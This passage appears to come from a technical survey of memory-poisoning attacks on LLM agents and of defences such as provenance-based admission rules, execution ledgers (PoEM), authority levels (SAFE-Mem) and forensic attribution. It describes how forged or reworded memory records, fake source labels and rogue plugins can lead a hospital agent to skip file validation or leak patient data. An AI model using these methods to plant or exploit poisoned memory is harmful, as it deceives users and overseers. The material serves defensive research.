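A memory system could also use provenance to decide whether to store a claim. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, a preprint from September 2026, introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to test rules for making this decision. Six agents work with a shared memory store for six rounds. The scenario fixes which documents each agent receives, which documents are copies and which claims are true. In one scenario, an agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that the board has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives a register document that confirms Kyle's appointment.

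The agents propose claims based on what they have read. For each claim, an admission rule selects one of four actions: add it to the shared store, request more evidence, keep it private or abstain. The rule uses the claim's cited sources and the beliefs already shared, but has no information about which claims are true or which sources copied others. At the end, another instance of the model answers a question using only the shared store.

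The study ran 100 configurations on each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the range across the models. Correct answers are reported as a share of the configurations that contained a true answer.

| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
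| Admit if a source supports it and none contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Let a language model decide | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Require independent support | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Require an authoritative source type | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Requiring independent support rejected true claims even more often than false ones, but the breakdown by scenario suggests that this depended partly on which agents received the evidence. In the 60 main configurations, the independence rules admitted no claims, true or false, on any model. All the true claims they admitted came from other configurations, in which one agent received two independent sources in the same round. Some of the main scenarios also contained independent confirmation, but a different agent received it. The rules checked only the sources cited for each claim, so they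 probably never counted the two pieces of evidence together. A system that pooled evidence across agents might do much better, but the benchmark does not test one.

The false claims that got through were the reworded copies described earlier. In tests with Qwen and Claude Opus 5, a variant that compared meaning instead of wording reduced the share of configurations in which a reworded false copy got in to 10%. But this variant doesn't check where texts came from, so it might also merge two independent reports that make exactly the same claim.

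The simple rules seem to leave useful information unused. On a separate set of 400 fixed cases, two small trained classifiers chose the benchmark's preferred action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best rule. But the classifiers were trained on other cases labelled in the same way, so part of their lead may come from learning how the benchmark assigns labels.

### The cost of a false source label

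The source-type rule has the best balance in the table. It stores a claim only if a recent, authoritative source such as a register document supports it and nothing contradicts it. It never stored a reworded false copy labelled as web text, but when the same kind of copy was labelled as a register document, the final model gave the false answer 70% of the time.

Every false claim that the rule admitted on any of the four models came from the ten configurations with a false label. The rate of 6% to 9% therefore mostly reflects the benchmark's design, in which one configuration in ten has a false label. The rate would have been zero without false labels and higher with more of them. The rule also gave no correct answers in the scenarios that never supplied an authoritative source.

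The safety of the rule therefore depends on who assigns the label. If the hospital's software labels a record as coming from the patient register because it fetched the record there, an outsider would have to break into the register or the software to plant a false record with that label. If the agent infers the label from the document's letterhead, the attacker only needs to make a PDF with a convincing letterhead.

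### False agreement without an attacker

The false claims in the benchmark are errors in documents, which the agents repeat with no intent to deceive. When the store admitted everything, agents running on Llama proposed an average of 7.4 false claims per configuration, mostly by restating a false claim without citing a source. The average on the other models was 0.6 to 0.8. In the ten configurations with an exact copy of a false claim, the Llama agents stored 132 false records, or about 13 per configuration, which is as many as the FARMA attacker planted in the earlier example.

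It is unclear how much of this repetition comes from agents reading one another's records. The study tested this on Qwen and Claude Opus 5 by preventing the agents from reading the shared store. On Claude Opus 5, claims per configuration fell from 8.3 to 2.2 but false claims stayed at 0.5, so most of what Claude's agents added after reading the store was evidently not false. The experiment did not include Llama, the model that repeated false claims most.

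When the store held a false belief and no true belief to contradict it, the final model repeated the false belief in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on which model was used. This is expected, because the prompt described the store as a memory of vetted beliefs and restricted the model to it. An agent that could search elsewhere might do better, but many agents have no other source for facts such as a partner clinic's procedures. For those agents, the decision to store a claim largely determines what they later say.

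A true belief in the store made a big difference. With one true and one false belief, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and named both answers in another 29%. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the false answer in 16% of its cases and Qwen in 60%. With three or more false beliefs against one true one, the model gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, which would fit a model swayed by how many beliefs support each answer. But that figure comes from only 24 cases, and with two false beliefs, the model gave only the false answer in none of eight cases.

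All the cases with both kinds of belief came from scenarios in which a later document confirmed the truth. The store also let agents contest, demote or replace a belief after such a confirmation, but none of the tested rules used these options. Across all tests, the store admitted 1,695 false beliefs and corrected none.

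## Limiting what a remembered claim can authorise

A hospital that uses the defences described so far should still expect some forged records to reach its agent's memory and stay there. It can reduce the harm by limiting what the agent may do based on any record. Votes and consensus checks give more influence to records that agree. The alternative is to keep the same limit however many records agree, so that 13 unverified logs cannot justify skipping validation if one cannot.

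A system can apply this rule by checking a claim against evidence the attacker cannot write, or by leaving the claim unchecked and restricting the actions it may influence.

### Checking memory against a log of what happened

Rahman and Kim took the approach of checking claims in August 2026, in the preprint *Proof-of-Execution Memory*. Their defence, PoEM, keeps a separate log, or ledger, of the safety steps that the agent has carried out. Only the trusted code that performs the agent's actions can write to the ledger, and it adds an event when a step actually runs. Event i contains the action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ, a step number sᵢ and the previous event's tag pᵢ. The code then computes the event's own tag:

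mᵢ = HMAC(k, aᵢ | xᵢ | sᵢ | pᵢ), where pᵢ = mᵢ₋₁

The HMAC is the same kind of keyed tag that SMSR attaches to records, and only the trusted code holds the key k. Each tag depends on the one before, so altering or removing an event in the middle breaks the chain. An attacker with access to the file could delete the newest events and leave a valid chain, but this would only make the agent repeat steps it had already done.

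Suppose a FARMA attacker has planted 13 logs implying that the agent has already validated Friday's discharge file. The agent retrieves four of them and decides to skip validation. Before the skip takes effect, a check in the trusted code recomputes every tag in the ledger and, without reading any of the 13 logs, looks for an event with the action "validate" and the discharge file as its subject. It finds none, so it overrides the agent and runs the validation.

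Now suppose the agent validated the file, but the import failed because the database was offline. The trusted code logged the validation when it ran. When a clerk asks for the import again, the agent remembers the earlier validation and proposes to skip repeating it. The ledger has a matching event, so the skip goes ahead. If any tag in the chain had been wrong, the ledger check would have refused the skip and the file would have been validated again.

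### How PoEM compares with five alternatives

Rahman and Kim tested PoEM, four other defences and an undefended agent in their health-records, question-answering and shopping scenarios. Under the always-execute rule, the agent ignores memory and performs the safety step every time. The last column gives the share of trials in which the agent had really performed the step and could skip it later.

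| Defence | Overt forgeries, attack success | Reworded forgeries, GPT-4o | Reworded forgeries, Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Anomaly detection | 78% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 100% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always execute | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

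The results for GPT-4o-mini were within one percentage point of those for GPT-4o. Signatures had no effect, because the system also signs forgeries written by an authorised plugin. The anomaly detector scored notes by how familiar their wording was. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286 and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold could have separated them well.

PoEM's score of zero follows almost directly from its design, because none of the forged claims had a matching event and the trusted code could overrule the agent. The result shows that the implementation works, but not how often PoEM would stop an attack on a real hospital.

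The always-execute rule was just as safe, so PoEM's benefit is the repeated work it saves. If validating a file takes seconds, the hospital might reasonably skip the ledger and validate every time. PoEM is more useful when the safety step takes up someone's time, as when a doctor has to confirm an order.

The tests of legitimate skips also gave every genuine claim a matching event, but some true claims at the hospital would have none. For example, if the clinic had validated a file before sending it, the hospital's ledger would not show that validation, and PoEM would validate the file again.

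Rahman and Kim then attacked PoEM directly. They forged an event without the key, relied on a real event for a different subject, and planted a note stating that the source was exempt from validation. PoEM blocked all three. A simpler version that checked only whether the step had ever run failed against the forged event and the event for another subject, so PoEM needs both the chain and the match on subject. The exemption note failed because PoEM blocks an unsupported skip whatever the agent's reason.

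### Where PoEM's protection ends

PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. If the hospital applies the check to validation but not to outgoing email, a forged record could still lead the agent to send patient data to the wrong address.

A ledger event also stays valid indefinitely, so if its subject were the clinic instead of the file, one real validation would let the agent skip every later one. Even a file name may be too broad, since someone could replace the file's contents. The hospital could use a fingerprint of the contents as the subject and set an expiry date for each event.

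The guarantee also fails if the attacker obtains the key or can call the trusted action code. A plugin with that access might validate a harmless file and register the event under another file's name.

The anomaly baseline was also simple, since it measured only word overlap. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and all three models date from 2024. Their age matters more for the attack rates than for PoEM's result, because PoEM does not rely on the model to detect a forgery.

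The check adds little delay. With 1,000 events in the ledger, it took 1.46 milliseconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a call to GPT-4o-mini. The time grows with the ledger because PoEM verifies the whole chain each time. With 100,000 events, the check took about 150 milliseconds.

### Storing a claim without acting on it

SAFE-Mem, the defence by Li and colleagues, instead restricts how the agent may use a claim. It sorts claims into five kinds, ordered by how much of the agent's conduct they affect:

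description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description only reports what a source stated. An attribute is a fact about a person or thing, and the agent's answers must be consistent with it. A preference guides the choices the agent makes for a user. A rule applies to every future case of some type, and a permission changes what the agent may do or whom it may trust.

Each claim c also has an authority, which is the strongest kind that its source can establish. A user's own message can establish a permission. A web page, email or tool output can establish only a description, even if the text states that the user wrote it. The agent may use the claim up to the lower of the two levels:

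level(c) = min(kind(c), authority(c))

Suppose an email to the hospital states that the agent may import the clinic's files without validation. The claim is a permission in kind, but it has only the authority of a description, so its level is description. The agent can report what the email said if a clerk asks. But answering whether a file needs validating requires a permission, so the system excludes the email's claim before it ranks any records. A thousand copies would have the same level, so none could enter the context.

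Li and colleagues prove this for any number of copies, provided that the system records the source of each input correctly. Summaries don't help the attacker either, because a claim takes the lowest authority of any text that was present when the model extracted it. The same rule applies to claims from the agent's own answers. Only an explicit request from the user to remember something can raise a claim's authority, and only to the kind of authority the user asked for.

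The tests used MPBench, and an attack again counts as successful if the agent endorsed or acted on the injected memory in its answer. The last two columns give the share of users' explicit requests to remember something for which the agent later recalled the information correctly when answering.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SAFE-Mem | Requests remembered, no defence | Requests remembered, SAFE-Mem |
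|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.6% | 75.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 83.1% |

When the attacks repeated their message in three to five paraphrased copies, their success rate stayed between 5.6% and 7.5% on GPT-4o-mini and ranged from 2.9% to 11.1% on GPT-5.6-terra. The 11.1% rate comes from only two successes in 18 cases.

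With SAFE-Mem on GPT-5.6-terra, the injected claim reached the context for the targeted request in 1.1% of attack cases, down from 30.2% without a defence. The claim was still stored in memory in 38.0% of cases, compared with 21.9% without a defence.

### What SAFE-Mem relies on

The proof applies only to requests that need more than a description, and a language model decides which requests those are. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human labels on 94.0% of requests and GPT-4o-mini on 85.3%. In attacks aimed at stealing credentials, GPT-4o-mini classified 44.1% of the requests as needing only a description, which let external claims through. These errors probably explain some of the attacks that succeeded.

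To simulate an attacker who knows the design, Li and colleagues rewrote the attacks in four ways, for example by signing a document as the account owner or adding a fake request to remember its contents. The attacks' success rate against SAFE-Mem rose by at most 1.4 percentage points. But the rewrites used fixed templates, so an attacker who searched for wording that confuses the model's judgments might do better.

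SAFE-Mem also lets a user's records authorise actions only for that user, which matters when several people share a memory. In a test with the MINJA attack on medical records, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient in response to 72.4% of the victim's questions, slightly more than the 66.7% without a defence. None of that code ran, because a check on tool calls blocked patient numbers that came only from another user's records. Without this per-user limit, 44.4% of the attacks reached execution.

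SAFE-Mem's threat model does not cover FARMA. It assumes that the attacker can't write directly to memory or falsify the record of where an input came from, whereas the FARMA attacker controls a plugin with write access. SAFE-Mem might still work if the hospital's software labelled everything from the plugin as external, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Authority that stays with the origin

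Louck's defence, TMA-NM, applies a stricter rule to actions with consequences, such as making payments, changing settings and sending data out. It uses a record's origin to decide what the record can support. A record from the user or a trusted tool can support these actions, but a note written by the agent can only inform an answer. Outside records and summaries of them can't support these actions either.

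The only exceptions are confirmation by two independent trusted parties and new approval from the user, both described earlier. Approval for a payment covers a specific account and amount and works only once, so an attacker cannot reuse it for another payment.

Louck checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state of a formal model. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. TLC found no violation in the model's 3,270 reachable states. It also confirmed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, even if the safe state is unreachable. Louck argues by hand that this result extends to any number of records and sessions.

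The proofs assume correct origin labels, independent trusted parties, and an attacker who can't control the user's approvals. A deployed system must also work out which remembered value the agent used in an action. Louck acknowledges that the system may fail to trace a value the agent assembles from several fragments in its context. An attacker could exploit this by splitting a false claim across several records.

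In tests on eight models, forged records with disguised origins led the agent to take the attacker's intended action 68% of the time without a defence and never with TMA-NM. With TMA-NM, the agent could still carry out every legitimate action that had trusted confirmation.

A smaller test on three models covered attacks by compromised trusted parties. One compromised party could not get an attack through, but two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three confirmations stopped attacks by two compromised parties. If the two belonged to the same organisation, the system counted them as one and blocked the attack.

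Li and colleagues also ran TMA-NM on MPBench. When they withheld every record derived from external content, only 0.5% to 2.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent remembered 2.0% to 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to keep. Most of those requests had arrived with external text. This result may overstate how much Louck's design would impair memory, because that design lets untrusted records appear in ordinary answers with their source marked. A narrower version that checked only security-related values still let 39.4% of attacks succeed.

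### Labels that survive between sessions

These restrictions depend on labels that last as long as the records do. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested FIDES, an earlier system that tracks trust within a session, on documents that agents stored in one session and retrieved in another. In the attack, a document that looked like company policy led agents to include customer or patient identifiers in reports. FIDES lost the trust label in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

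Memory-persistent information-flow control saves the label "external" as part of the stored record. When an agent retrieves that record, a filter removes instructions about which data fields to include. The method blocked 107 of 110 attacks.

Although the label persists, the protection still depends on the filter detecting the instruction. Ahad and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade the filter by rewording the instruction, a weakness SENTINEL shares. A summary could also include the document's content and enter memory with an internal label.

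### Beliefs with no execution log

PoEM can check whether the hospital's agent validated a file, because the agent's own software performs that step, but it can't check whether the partner clinic validates its files. The best it can do is validate the file whatever the agent believes about the clinic, so that the belief doesn't affect the decision.

The restrictions help less with questions that ask only for information. In SAFE-Mem, a question about the world needs only a description, so any email or web page in memory may supply the answer. If retrieved claims with equal authority contradict one another, the agent reports the disagreement. But it compares only the four claims it retrieves, so it will find no disagreement if forgeries fill all four places. Li and colleagues state that SAFE-Mem's scope excludes false facts that do not borrow anyone's authority. Louck reports that untrusted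 records continued to bias answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM.

A biased answer can still lead to a harmful action. Suppose a clerk asks whether the clinic validates its files, and the agent answers yes because of forged emails. The clerk might then tell the agent to skip validation from now on. That instruction comes from a real user, so SAFE-Mem would give it full authority. PoEM would still block the agent from skipping validation if the hospital had connected that step to PoEM.

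For beliefs of this kind, the agent needs current evidence from outside its memory, such as a reply from the clinic or the result of a query to a trusted register. If no such evidence exists, the agent can say where its claim came from and leave the decision to the clerk. "An email from the clinic states that it validates its files" is accurate even if the email is wrong, and gives the clerk a reason to check.

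### Finding the records behind a harmful act

If the agent does something harmful anyway, the operator has to find out why and might not suspect the agent's memory. Ahad and colleagues took 64 cases in which a poisoned record had caused harm and applied an existing method for finding the cause from the agent's logs. The method attributed the harm to the model in all 64. An operator who acted on that result would retrain the model and leave the poisoned record in place.

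Counterfactual Composition Testing deletes one record from memory, reruns the agents several times and takes a majority vote on whether the harm still occurs. It starts with the record that the agents retrieve most often. If the harm continues, the method restores that record and tries the next one, until it finds a record whose removal stops the harm. It identified the cause in 21 of 24 attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

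In the other three scenarios, the model continued to include patient identifiers after the poisoned document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to medical vocabulary in outputs that the agents had earlier saved to memory.

MemAudit, Tan and colleagues' method, combines a similar replay with its contradiction score and gives the replay 60% of the weight. A filter that removed the same number of records using only contradictions between close neighbours left attack success at 58% to 79%, far higher than with MemAudit, so contradiction alone was a poor guide to which records had caused the harm.

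### When one forgery can replace another

Both methods remove one record at a time, so they can miss forgeries when any one of them is enough to cause the harm. A large set of forgeries makes this worse. Suppose the agent retrieves four records, and the attacker has planted 13 that all rank above the genuine logs. When either method deletes one retrieved forgery and reruns the agent, the next-ranked forgery takes its place. The auditor would have to remove ten at once before a genuine log reached the context.

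Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove that testing records one by one misses harmful records that can substitute for one another. They propose using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. A record's Shapley value is the average change it causes when the records are added to an empty context in every possible order.

Suppose forgeries A and B can each cause the agent to skip validating a file. The result is 1 if the agent validates the file and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever forgery is added first lowers the result from 1 to 0, and adding the other changes nothing. Each comes first in half of all orders, so each gets a score of −1/2. Removing each forgery separately would have given both a score of zero, because the other would still cause the skip.

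If the context held n interchangeable forgeries, each would score −1/n. Ten forgeries would score only −0.1 each, and since MeClear ignores effects below a set tolerance, a large group might escape it. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly, from 16 for four records to more than a million for 20, so MeClear limits computation by testing a random sample of orders.

In tests on ten sets of long conversations, MeClear found 85.9% of the harmful memories the researchers had inserted and restored the correct result in 82.3% of tasks. This was 25.5 percentage points better than removing one record at a time. The tests covered harmful memories in general and did not include an attacker who adapted to the method. MeClear also needs a way to score whether the agent's result is correct, which an investigator may not have.

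No reported result for MemAudit or Counterfactual Composition Testing isolates this problem. Tan and colleagues' main tests used MINJA, which plants many similar records. Some of those records may have been interchangeable, but the tests did not measure how many. Ahad and colleagues tested only single-document attacks. They note that an attack spread over several records would require searching through combinations of records, and the number of combinations could double with each record added to the store.

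Research on document retrieval offers some encouraging evidence. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) reports that its attribution method, RAGOrigin, remained effective when the number of poisoned texts varied from question to question, while two methods that relied on a single measure of each text's contribution did poorly. The tests did not involve agents that write new records from old ones, so they don't show how well the method would work on agent memory.

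### Repairing memory and earlier actions

Repair requires finding the forged records and deleting them along with any copies or summaries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where a deleted record may survive, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores. If the hospital deletes a forged email but keeps a summary of it, the agent still has access to the false claim.

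Deleting every false record may not restore the right answer. In one case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent stored the wrong label for a button on a web page, then a factual statement based on that label, then a short answer based on that statement. Several repair methods deleted all three records, but the agent still answered wrongly, and with one method it produced the original false label again. The preprint's own method also cancelled the steps that relied on the false label and repeated them, including the visit to the web page. The agent then stored the correct label and gave the right answer.

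Repair can also remove harmless memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. After successful attacks, repair removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. It did both in 56.1%.

One way to reduce this damage is to lower a suspect record's influence and restore that influence if the record proves harmless. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested this on a medical-records agent. Accuracy was 85.03% at the best recovery setting and 67.38% when suspect records could not recover. On a question-answering agent, accuracy fell from 61.20% to 38.00% without recovery, and one measure of attack success returned to 100%. The paper found the best settings by comparing results on the same tasks, so a hospital might not know in advance which setting to use.

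The benchmark in *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 malicious entries, some of which put an instruction inside an otherwise genuine record. No automatic method could remove those instructions without also destroying the genuine facts, so the system sets such records aside for a person to review. For the other kinds of poison, knowing each record's source and being able to restore an earlier state were much more useful than looking for suspicious content, which scored 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1.

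Many agents cannot return to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered, and none of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

Restoring memory also leaves the agent's past actions in place. If forged logs led the hospital's agent to import 30 files without validation, deleting the logs does not correct the errors already in the patient database. *Always-On Agents* recommends that every action keep a link to the records that justified it. With those links, the hospital could find the 30 files and validate them.
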